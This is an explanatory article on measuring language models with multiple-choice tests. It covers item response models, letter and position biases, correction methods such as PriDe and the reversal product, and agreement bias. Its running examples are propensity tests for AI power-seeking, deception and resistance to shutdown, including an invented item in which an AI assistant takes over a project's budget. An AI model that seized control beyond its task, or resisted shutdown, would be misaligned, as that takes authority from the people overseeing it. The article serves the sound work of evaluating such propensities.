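# Separating answer-order, letter-label and agreement biases from preferences in language-model choice tests

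## What a choice test of a language model measures

A choice item is a question with a fixed set of answer options, from which the respondent must choose one. Evaluators give choice items to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents, partly to test what a model knows and partly to find out what it tends to do. A tendency to choose one kind of behaviour over another is called a propensity. It differs from an ability, because a model may be able to write a deceptive email but hardly ever choose to. To measure a propensity, the evaluator marks one option in each item as the keyed option, the one that counts towards the propensity, and calculates how often the model picks it.

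A test of power-seeking might have ten items, each describing a situation in which an AI system could gain more control than its task needs and offering two options, A and B. If the power-seeking option is A in eight items and B in the other two, a model that always answers A scores 80% and a model that always answers B scores 20%. The wording of the options had no effect on either model's answers, so neither has shown any power-seeking. An evaluator who saw only the two scores would still report a large difference in power-seeking between the models.

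A language model's answer usually depends partly on what the options say and partly on how the test presents them. The effect of position and letter varies a good deal between models. A score of 80% might therefore come from the content, the letter, or a mixture, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the percentage alone. To distinguish them, the evaluator needs an explicit account of how the model produces an answer.

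### From answers to a latent variable

A propensity is a latent variable, a quantity that the evaluator cannot observe directly and infers from the pattern of many answers. An item response model is a formula used for this inference, and it gives the probability of each answer as a function of the respondent's latent variables and the item's parameters. Educational testers developed these formulas for pupils sitting exams, but in the work described here the respondents are language models.

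For an item with two options, the formula is ordinary logistic regression, except that the predictor is unobserved. Write θ for the respondent's level on the trait and P for the probability of choosing the keyed option. The log-odds of that choice rise in a straight line with θ:

log [P / (1 − P)] = a(θ − b)

Solving for P gives the two-parameter logistic model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models* (Penfield, 2014) explains that b is the trait level at which P equals one half, and that a, the item's slope, sets how steeply the curve climbs. Some writers call the slope the item's loading or discrimination. In an exam, b is the difficulty of the question. In a propensity test, b is better read as the trait level above which the keyed option becomes the more likely choice. With b = 0 and a slope of 2, a respondent at θ = 1 picks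 the keyed option 88% of the time and a respondent at θ = −1 picks it 12% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the evaluator learns much less about the respondent from a single answer.

Software usually estimates the trait levels and the item parameters together from a table with one row per model and one column per item. The zero point and unit of θ are arbitrary, so analysts commonly fix them by assuming θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the population.

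Suppose all ten power-seeking items have a slope of 1 and b = 0. The model that always answers A gives the keyed answer on eight of them, so the trait level that fits it best is the one where P = 0.8, which is θ = 1.39. The formula therefore places the always-A model well over a standard deviation above average in power-seeking, and the always-B model equally far below. The item response model has not corrected the raw percentage, because it has only one number per respondent and that number includes the effect of the letter.

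### One curve for each option

The two-parameter model records only whether the respondent picked the keyed option. With three or more options, that throws away which of the others it picked. Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, kept that information by giving every option k its own slope a_k and its own intercept c_k. The probability of an option is proportional to exp(slope × trait + intercept):

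P(k) = exp(a_k θ + c_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j θ + c_j)

The sum runs over all the options of the item. The slope describes how an option's appeal changes with the trait, and the intercept is its appeal to a respondent at θ = 0. Only differences between options matter, because adding the same amount to every exponent does not change the probabilities. Analysts therefore need a constraint, and *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes each item's slopes sum to zero and its intercepts sum to zero. With two options, Bock's formula reduces to the two-parameter model, whose slope is then the difference between the two options' slopes.

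In an invented item that illustrates the formula, an AI assistant notices that nobody is managing a project's budget. It can take over the budget (slope 1, intercept 0), ask the manager (slope −1, intercept 0.5) or leave the matter alone (slope 0, intercept −0.5).

| Trait level θ | Take over | Ask the manager | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7% | 82% | 11% |
| 0 | 31% | 51% | 19% |
| 1 | 69% | 15% | 15% |

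Recording which wrong option was chosen can be useful even in ability testing. On twenty vocabulary items, Bock found that scoring every option separately made estimates substantially more precise for people below the median and left precision about the same for those above it. Fei and colleagues fitted an extended version of Bock's method to 189 language models and 31,554 items, and found that knowing which wrong option a model favoured roughly doubled the information an item gave about ability.

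Option-level scoring also helps in studying a bias toward the letter A, because recording which option the model chose also records that option's position. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nominal formula reduces to the two-parameter one when respondents who miss the right answer are spread evenly over the remaining options. This condition does not hold for a model that favors the first option.

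However, Bock's formula cannot use that record on its own, because its intercepts are the same for every respondent. They can represent an option that everybody finds attractive, but not a position that one particular model finds attractive. Fei and colleagues warn that leaving such a preference out of the formula may bias both the trait estimate and the option parameters. To correct for this, they estimate an extra number for each printed position for each model.

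### Propensities with an ideal band

Both formulas come from the testing of ability, where more is better. Propensities often behave differently, since too much caution can spoil a decision as surely as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into the response curve. Each item has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the probability of choosing the best option is a product of two logistic curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper:

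P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and A is a constant that scales the peak, midway between the limits, to 1. The slope is steeper for narrow bands, which keeps P near one half at the limits. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the model reduces to the two-parameter model. In one of the paper's examples, a system that likes red things must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose the wrong one. If the blue pot holds $200, it takes a much stronger liking, so the ideal band is wider.

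The four propensities tested were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion over introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Each had about 350 items with three options. Two options suited respondents biased towards one pole or the other, and no strongly biased respondent should pick the third. The answer scored as correct was the one an unbiased agent would give, so a model's θ depended on which items it failed, not on how many risk-averse choices, for example, it made. GPT-4.1 assigned each item its band using a written rubric that ran from −3 to +3, so the researchers could estimate θ for one model at a time, without a population.

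Twelve models took the tests, first with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and then with seven system prompts that called for different levels of preference, from absolute preference for one pole to absolute preference for the other. For most combinations of model and propensity, the instructed and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or more. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict each model's successes on six benchmarks that weren't built around a propensity. Adding the items' propensity bands to its inputs slightly raised its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks successes above failures, by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of its training. On new items from benchmarks it had trained on, the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

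The paper and its appendices do not describe shuffling or rotating the answer options, and they report no item given twice with its options in different orders. In the four sample items that the paper prints, the best option comes first, third, third and second, so the correct letter evidently varies. The paper does not report how often the best option appears in each position across all 1,412 items.

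A fixed habit of answering A is a greater concern for the scores without a system prompt, which describe a model's default behaviour, than for the steering results. A model with that habit could not follow an instruction to seek risk, so the steering results are good evidence that the content of the options affected the answers. The scores without a system prompt do not provide that evidence. A model that always answered A would succeed on every item where the best option came first, and its estimated propensity would depend on which bands those items had.

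Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored −2.79 on risk aversion with no system prompt, which is strongly risk-seeking. It scored only −0.27 when instructed to have an absolute preference for the maximum possible upside, and +1.33 when instructed to have no preference. The default score may reflect a real preference that the long instructions disturb, or some of it may reflect a way of answering that has nothing to do with risk. A second run with the options in another order would have helped distinguish these explanations.

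### Trait variance and method variance

In psychology, a response style is a consistent way of answering that does not depend on what the item says. By this definition, always answering A is a response style. *Estimation of Response Styles Using the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model* (2020), a tutorial on fitting such styles, lists extreme responding (choosing the ends of a rating scale), midpoint responding, and acquiescence (the tendency to agree with a statement) as examples. It warns that response styles can produce illusory correlations between variables.

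Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described every test as a "trait-method unit", a trait combined with a procedure for measuring it. Scores differ between respondents partly because the respondents differ on the trait (trait variance) and partly because they react differently to the procedure (method variance). To estimate how much each contributes, a researcher needs more than one trait and more than one method. When two tests use the same method, a high correlation between their scores may reflect similar traits or only the shared method.

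One of Campbell and Fiske's examples, from an earlier study of attitudes to authority, bears closely on language models. The study measured people's attitudes to their father, boss and peers, once by interview and once by a checklist of descriptive words. Within the interviews, attitudes to father and boss correlated at .64, but attitude to father correlated just as highly with attitude to peers, who have no authority. Across the two methods, the father–boss correlations fell to .19 and .08, and attitude to boss in the interview did not agree with attitude to boss on the checklist (−.10). Campbell and Fiske concluded that there was no evidence of a generalized attitude to authority, despite the .64 correlation.

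They add that whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester wants to measure. Acquiescence distorts the results of a political opinion test, but some tests are designed to measure it. Similarly, a pull towards the letter A is method variance to someone measuring power-seeking, but it might be the trait of interest to someone studying how models process lists.

A method dimension is a latent variable that represents the effect of the test format rather than the trait. In Bock's response formula, each option's exponent contains a trait term and an intercept. A method dimension adds a third term, which is the product of the respondent's level on that dimension, a slope, and a number indicating whether the option has the feature that triggers the bias. For a bias towards the letter A, that number is 1 for the option labelled A and 0 for the others.

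Such a term can have a very large effect. In the tutorial's worked example, the items measure quality of life on a seven-point scale, and the method dimension is a tendency to choose the ends of the scale. Two respondents have an equally poor quality of life, three units below average. The one who strongly avoids the ends picks the lowest category 3% of the time, while the one who is strongly drawn to them picks it 94% of the time.

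For the always-A model, the new term lets the fit attribute the answers to the letter A rather than to a preference for power. This works only because two of the ten items have their keyed option under B. If all ten had it under A, a bias toward A and a preference for power would predict the same answers, and no formula could distinguish them.

### Why a shared factor is attractive, and why format is its rival

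Evaluators usually run more than one test and look for a shared factor, a single latent variable that influences the answers to items from different tests. One reason is to find redundancy. If five benchmarks measure the same thing, a few items can replace all five, and averaging the benchmarks as though they were independent counts one behaviour five times. Another reason is to explain why scores on different tests are related. For example, models that score high on power-seeking might also score high on deception and on resisting shutdown. A single disposition behind all three would be a more serious finding than three unrelated tendencies, and it might predict behaviour in situations that no test covers.

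*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of this kind across eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. The factor analysis required complete scores, which 134 of the models had. The benchmarks mostly collect free-text answers, which a separate program scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' estimated levels, and three factors explained 77%. The researchers named these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

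Refusal strictness combines scores from several benchmarks. Scores on those that reward refusing harmful requests count positively, and scores on one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful count negatively. A model that refused everything would score high on the harmful requests and low on the harmless ones. Whether to call that a trait or a response style again depends on what the tester wants to know.

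The contextual-harm factor is more troubling because a shared scoring method could explain it. The factor rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, whose scores correlate at .58. They are the only two of the eight that use string matching, in which a program checks the answer for set pieces of text. The other six use some kind of trained model as the judge. AdvBench and HarmBench both test refusal of harmful requests, yet HarmBench falls under the refusal-strictness factor.

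The scoring explanation is only a rival, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test it. They also give a reason unrelated to scoring for keeping the factor separate, which is that the two benchmarks lack the refusal group's trade-off with over-refusal. They say that their factor names summarise patterns and are not validated constructs, and that they cannot cleanly decide between two dimensions and three from their data. Scoring AdvBench again with a trained judge would test the scoring explanation directly.

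Choice tests are more exposed to this problem because a suite of them may share nearly everything except the subject: the number of options, the letters, the wording of the instructions, and even the placement of the keyed option first. If tests of power-seeking, deception and resistance to shutdown each have the keyed option under A in eight items out of ten, models that lean towards A will score higher on all three than models that lean towards B. A factor analysis of those scores could produce one strong shared factor even if the models had no common disposition other than letter bias.

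## Preferences for positions and letter labels

A model that keeps answering A may be responding to the letter, or to the fact that A comes first. A position preference is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and a label preference is a tendency to choose it because of its letter or symbol. In an ordinary choice item the two coincide, since A always comes first and D last. *PageRecall* (2026) reports a typical case from a system that answers questions from scientific papers. Over 50 questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly across the four letters. Either a preference for the letter D or a preference for the last option would produce those counts.

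Replacing the letters with bullet points removes a label preference but may not remove a position preference. Whether a model prefers the letter or the place in the list also determines which of the two a method dimension should represent.

### Moving letters and positions separately

To tell the two preferences apart, an experimenter has to break the link between letter and place. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, did this with three rearrangements of each question. Applied to a four-option version of the earlier budget item, they look like this:

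| Version | 1st line | 2nd line | 3rd line | 4th line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. take over | B. ask | C. wait | D. report |
| Only the letters reversed | D. take over | C. ask | B. wait | A. report |
| Lines reversed, each keeping its letter | D. report | C. wait | B. ask | A. take over |
| Contents reversed under fixed letters | A. report | B. wait | C. ask | D. take over |

A model that always picks the letter A switches from "take over" to "report" when only the letters move, and goes back to "take over" when whole lines move. A model that always picks the first line stays with "take over" when only the letters move, and switches to "report" when whole lines move. Both models switch to "report" in the last version, where the answers swap places but the letters don't. Most evaluators use this version when they shuffle options, so they can detect a bias but can't tell which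 of the two it is.

Real models can come very close to these extremes. Wei and colleagues ran the rearrangements on Winogrande, a benchmark of sentences with a gap and two candidate words to fill it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model changed its answer on 97% of questions when whole lines moved and on 4% when only the letters moved, so it was choosing almost entirely by position. The 13-billion-parameter version changed its answer on 4% of questions when whole lines moved and on 89% when only the letters moved, so it was choosing by letter. Both models changed practically every answer when the contents moved under fixed letters, so that test alone would not have shown that their biases differed.

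Another approach is to remove the letters and measure the remaining bias. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, studied Laya, a small decision model whose normal input has no letters. It reads a list of options and scores each one without generating text. Its developers had noted in their code that five identical options received scores spread over 3.59 units on the log scale. Khan and L gave Laya 951 questions with the options in several orders, and it changed its answer at least once on 25.8% of them. The rate was 54% in the third of questions where Laya was least confident and 8% in the third where it was most confident. Further training on questions with shuffled options cut the overall rate to 7.2%, while training on the same questions without shuffling cut it to 11.4%.

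### The early findings

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to find the option orders that most helped and most hurt each model. The gap between best and worst accuracy ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points. GPT-4 had a 13-point gap even on a logic test where it normally scored 92%. These gaps are upper limits because they combine the most damaging order for every question. Reshuffling the whole test once would change accuracy much less.

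The researchers conjectured that order matters when a model is uncertain between two or three leading options and a position preference then decides which one it picks. One question that was order-sensitive for both models asked what most items in shops are "even when they are on sale", and the leading options were "overpriced" and "expensive". When the researchers asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions.

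Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, investigated whether letters or positions were responsible. They tested 20 models, partly on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama 30B scored 53% with the options in their original order, 68% when the correct answer was always A, and 41% when it was always D. They summarised such differences by calculating accuracy separately for the questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and taking the standard deviation of the four figures.

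For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this standard deviation was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B could label an option anywhere in the list, left it at 5.1. Removing the letters and asking the model to write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label preference was a primary cause and that position preference was present but irregular. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B still showed considerable bias without the letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on some tests, possibly because the two preferences had been partly offsetting each other. Removing the letters also requires the model to produce or score a whole phrase, which may account for some of the improvement.

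Both studies used only questions with a right answer. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions without one. The questions came from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly questionnaire on matters such as sex, schooling and health insurance. All the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias persisted when the researchers randomised the position of the option labelled A, so it was at least partly a label preference.

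Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all orders of the options. For models without instruction training, the averaged answers were close to an even split across the options, whatever the question. Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question. Earlier researchers had used similar surveys to identify which social groups a model best represents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a simpler explanation for many of those results, which was that models appeared closest to whichever groups had answers nearest to an even split. This is the most worrying of the early findings for someone measuring propensities, because it suggests that there may be very little left to measure once the format effects are removed.

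### Which preference is stronger, and for which option

Wei and colleagues came to a different conclusion from Zheng and colleagues. They tested PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 on six benchmarks, and in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, the models changed more answers when whole lines moved than when only the letters moved. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 31% of its answers when whole lines moved and 24% when only the letters moved. Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern across its three sizes.

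The two results for GPT-3.5 are based on different measures, which could explain why they appear to conflict. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, whereas the standard deviation used by Zheng and colleagues responds only to changes that favour the same letter or position across many questions. If position biases a model towards the first option on one question and the last on another, it changes many answers but hardly affects the standard deviation. Both groups could therefore be right if position changes more answers but letters bias them more consistently. Neither group tested this explanation, and they also used different versions of GPT-3.5.

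Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, doubted that anyone had established whether the bias comes from positions or letters. They moved options together with their letters in 11 models, repeating a test that Zheng and colleagues had used as evidence against position preference. The change in bias varied too widely between models to support a conclusion. They then replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order, and shuffled the symbols and the option texts separately. The bias still changed unpredictably, and they could not say how much position preference and label preference each contributed.

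The favoured option also differs between closely related models. On MMLU, Alzahrani and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B did best when the correct answer was always A (66%, against 23% when it was always D). Its chat version did best at B, and Llama 2 13B did best at C. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that Falcon 40B did best at C and its instruction-trained version did best at D. It is therefore unsafe to assume that models in general prefer A, or that a preference estimated on one version holds for the next.

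Attali and Bar-Hillel (2003) found in *Guess where* that test takers faced with a single isolated question prefer middle positions to end positions by up to 3 or 4 to 1. The effect is much weaker in real four-option tests, where about 55% of wrong answers fall in the two central positions, compared with 50% if they were spread evenly. Questions with the correct answer in the middle were easier and had a lower slope, meaning they discriminated less well between strong and weak candidates. Wei and colleagues found a similar preference in most of the models they tested, which leaned towards B or C. Llama 2 7B instead chose A on 57% of a set of school science questions and never chose D.

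Models also show position preferences when they write questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) found that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all of them underused D. Removing the letters made the models put the correct answer first more often, so letters may sometimes weaken a position preference. Evaluators who use model-written questions therefore need to check where the correct answers are placed.

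Worked examples in the prompt can also bias a model's choices. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made up 1,000 questions from random words, each with four random options and one arbitrarily marked correct, so understanding the questions can't raise accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The prompt also contained five solved examples, and when the researchers moved the "correct" option to a given position, they moved it in the examples too. Some models then scored above 95% by picking up the pattern from the examples. When the researchers instead labelled every option with the same dash and asked for the full text of the answer, several models fell close to 25%, though others stayed near 50%. On real benchmarks, the same change cut the variance of accuracy across answer orders to about a third.

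### Larger and newer models

Most of these models are now old. In October 2026, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the answer-moving test on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). They placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. The last column of the table gives the largest difference found among Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish translations of the questions. All figures are in percentage points and are for models answering without an extended thinking mode.

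| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step, worst other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

The smallest model is more biased than the rest, which supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased. The trend is less consistent among the other models. For example, Qwen3-235B has a bigger gap than Qwen3-32B when it answers directly. Asking the model to reason first reduced bias more clearly than size did, at least in English. In other languages, gaps could still be large with reasoning, such as 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic.

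They also describe models with a thinking mode, which reason at length in writing before answering, as almost immune. The evidence on multiple-choice questions comes from two DeepSeek models, and one of them had little bias left to remove. The letters stayed in alphabetical order throughout, so none of these figures separates the effect of the label from the effect of position.

### One bias score, two behaviours

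A single gap or standard deviation also hides how many answers depend on the order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an exact way to split such a score.

Each question is first presented once for each rotation of its options. With four options, the orders are 1, 2, 3, 4; 4, 1, 2, 3; 3, 4, 1, 2; and 2, 3, 4, 1. Each option's content appears once under each letter, so these are balanced orders, meaning that every option appears equally often in every position.

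A question flips if the model's chosen content changes in at least one rotation, and the flip rate is the share of questions that flip. One of the paper's examples asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. The small model Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, though A stood for heat, electrical, solar and light in turn. It was right in the original order, so a test that used only that order would have credited it with knowing the answer.

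A question that doesn't flip cannot make the letter counts uneven. The model picks the same content each time, that content visits each letter once, and the four answers fall on A, B, C and D. Any unevenness must come from the questions that flip. Write K for the number of options, FL for the flip rate, g for the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on a given letter, and f for the share of all answers on that letter. Then

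f = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f − 1/K = FL × (g − 1/K)

This holds for every letter, so the standard deviations across letters have the same relation:

SD(f) = FL × SD(g)

Ok and colleagues call SD(f) the pooled SD and SD(g) the positional skew. The pooled SD is a familiar kind of bias score and equals the flip rate times the positional skew. This equality depends on balanced orders. Under a single order, if the power-seeking option is usually A, a model that really prefers that option in every item will answer A most of the time.

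Two invented models, each given 100 four-option questions in all four rotations, show why the split is useful:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 40 | 8 |
| Their answers on A, B, C, D | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Positional skew | 0.087 | 0.433 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% | 31%, 23%, 23%, 23% |
| Pooled SD | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Models X and Y have identical letter counts. Model Y answers 92 questions by their content and defaults to A on the other eight. Model X changes its answer on 40 questions and leans only mildly towards A. Ok and colleagues found a similar pair in real models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, had almost the same pooled SD from opposite combinations of the two factors.

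The study covered 41 checkpoints (released versions of downloadable models) from seven families, and 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. Across model-benchmark pairs, flip rate and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.95. The skew was weakly related to accuracy, at −0.33.

Accuracy limits how often a model can flip, which accounts for part of the first correlation. When a model flips on a question, at least one of its answers is wrong, so a model that is right 90% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 40% of them. Four-option questions have no such limit when accuracy is 75% or lower, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

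Flips were also concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between these probabilities in the original order and tested how well a small gap predicted a flip. The median AUC was 0.85, which means that a randomly chosen flipping question had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among questions that a model got wrong in every order, the figure was still 0.76, so the size of the gap does not just reflect difficulty. This is much better evidence for Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture than they had themselves, although it is still a correlation.

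The answers that flipped were skewed towards the letters that the same model favoured on a separate sample of questions. Because each letter stayed in its usual position, this skew may reflect a preference for the letters, their positions or both.

Three recent OpenAI models needed a control that the downloadable models did not, because they can give different answers to the same prompt. Ok and colleagues therefore gave them one of the option orders twice. On 535 MMLU questions, GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.7% of its answers when the prompt was repeated and 1.6% when the options were reordered. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers under reordering, 21.0% compared with 16.8% under repetition. On exam questions, order therefore has little or no effect of its own on Sol and Terra, and most of Luna's apparent order sensitivity is inconsistency that would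 have appeared without reordering.

### What the two main corrections do

Researchers can reduce these effects by estimating the model's letter preference and dividing it out, or by asking the question with the options in two orders and combining the answers. For example, suppose a model answering a two-option question gives the power-seeking option a probability of 0.8 when it is labeled A and 0.4 when it is labeled B.

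Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior preference for the letter times a preference for the content under it. In the example, letter A had a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, and letter B had 0.2 and 0.4. The geometric means are 0.69 for A and 0.28 for B. Each option appears once under each letter, so the content preferences cancel when the means are rescaled to add up to 1, which gives a prior of 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. Dividing each observed probability by its letter's prior and rescaling again gives the power-seeking option a probability of 0.62 in both orders.

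To avoid rotating the options in every item, PriDe estimates the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the items, and applies the average to the rest. It works without the correct answers but requires the model's probabilities for the letters, which some commercial models do not provide.

The reversal product, from Wei and colleagues, presents each item in both orders and multiplies the two probabilities that each option receives. The power-seeking option gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the other option gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the method selects the power-seeking option.

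When a two-option question is asked in both orders, any fixed letter preference cancels, because each option is A once and B once. With four options, reversing the order cancels only some letter preferences. It swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference that falls in equal steps from A to D cancels, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains in full. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for the two options that appear as A and D.

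Ok and colleagues compared the methods on the benchmarks with four or ten options. Without correction, moving the correct answer from letter to letter changed accuracy by an average of 16.7 points. PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points, the reversal product reduced it to 8.2, and applying PriDe and then the reversal product reduced it to 5.3.

By that measure the two methods are about equally good, but they work on different factors. PriDe lowered the skew by roughly a third and did not change the flip rate. The reversal product removed about a third of the flips and lowered the skew by roughly a quarter. It also made comparisons between models more stable. Without correction, 15.4% of model pairs changed places depending on the order of the options. PriDe left that figure unchanged, while the reversal product cut it to 10.6%.

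PriDe barely changes the flip rate because it applies one average preference to every question. With PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, criticize correction methods in general on the same grounds, arguing that applying the same adjustment in every order does not make the answers agree. They prefer to average each option's probability over all possible orders, which guarantees that the result does not depend on order. This requires running the model on 24 orders for four options and 120 for five. They also propose measuring bias by the variance of each option's probability across all orders, which captures shifts too small to change the chosen answer.

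A method can lower the flip rate without improving the answers. For about two in five of the questions that the reversal product stabilised, the stable answer was wrong, and it was usually the option the model had already chosen most often.

### Questions without a right answer

Almost all of these measurements come from tests of knowledge or reasoning. Propensity items have no right answer, but the flip rate and the skew do not use an answer key, so an evaluator can compute both in the same way for a test of power-seeking. If each item of the ten-item test appeared in both orders, the always-A model would have a flip rate of 100%, and its power-seeking score would fall from 80% to 50%.

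An evaluator can also use the keyed option in place of the correct one, putting it first in every item, then second, and so on, to see how much the score changes. The score cannot change by more than the flip rate between any two rotations, because an item that doesn't flip counts the same way in both.

If the keyed option were equally likely to be any of the four contents, moving every keyed option from B to A would raise the scores of models X and Y by 8 points each on average. An evaluator who only wanted an overall score could treat the two models alike. But an item response model uses the individual answers, and under a single order, 40 of model X's answers would depend partly on the arrangement, compared with 8 of model Y's.

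The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Strong models rarely flip on exam questions because one option usually stands out as correct. Propensity items are often deliberate dilemmas in which more than one option has merit, and flips are concentrated on such close calls. The tiny effect of reordering on GPT-6.1 Sol's exam answers is therefore a weak reason to skip the reordering check when testing its preferences. Among these studies, the census questions are the most similar to propensity items, but the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested are several generations old.

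A flip on an exam question shows that the model's grasp of the answer is weak, but a flip on a propensity item, which has no right answer, may show that the model is close to indifferent. That is a legitimate finding about its propensities, and the reversal product would hide it by returning a definite choice even when the two products are nearly equal. An evaluator who keeps the answer from each order, or the probabilities behind it, can still tell a firm preference from a marginal one.

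## Agreement bias and the pull of "yes" and "no"

Printing the options in both orders cannot correct for a bias toward saying yes. If a power-seeking item asks "Would you take over the budget?", "yes" counts as the power-seeking answer in either order, so a model that always says yes scores 100% on items like this.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that acquiescence, the tendency to agree, has an effect of about 10% on people's survey answers. One explanation is that respondents dislike contradicting the apparent authority behind a questionnaire. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so Braun thought it reasonable to expect the same tendency in them.

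### Early tests for acquiescence

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation for agreement bias. They took 176 two-option opinion questions from a Pew Research survey and reworded each one to suggest its first option. For example, a question about whether the United States had become more united or more divided was reworded to begin "Wouldn't you agree", with "Yes" as A and "No" as B. They sampled 50 answers to each version and compared how often the model chose A. Six models chose A significantly more often after the rewording, by 2 to 19 percentage points. One chose it 12 points less often, and two showed no significant change.

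This is weak evidence of acquiescence, because changes that do not affect people's answers also shifted the model's. The leading wording raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's choice of A by 6 points, but typos and scrambled letters in the original questions lowered it by 12 to 29 points. Braun also objects to the phrase "wouldn't you agree", because "yes" and "no" are ambiguous as answers to a negative question.

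Braun tested five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on 7,595 questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question had five wordings. The neutral one offered two named options, such as "Definition" or "Other". The remaining four asked for a yes or a no: "Is the sentence defining a term?", "Do you agree that…", "Don't you agree that…" and "Do you disagree that…".

In English, all five models gave more negative answers when the question was phrased as yes/no. The number of answers equivalent to "Other" rose by 31% to 203% under the plain yes/no wording, and by 29% to 187% under "Do you agree". Under "Do you disagree", four of the five models said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that the models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish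 showed no consistent pattern.

The result for "Do you disagree" depends on the baseline. Answering "no" there puts the text in the named category, so the matching neutral answer is the first option, not the second. The table restates Braun's English counts as the share of questions on which each model put the text in the named category.

| Model | Neutral: first option | Plain yes/no: "yes" | "Do you agree": "yes" | "Do you disagree": "no" |
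|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
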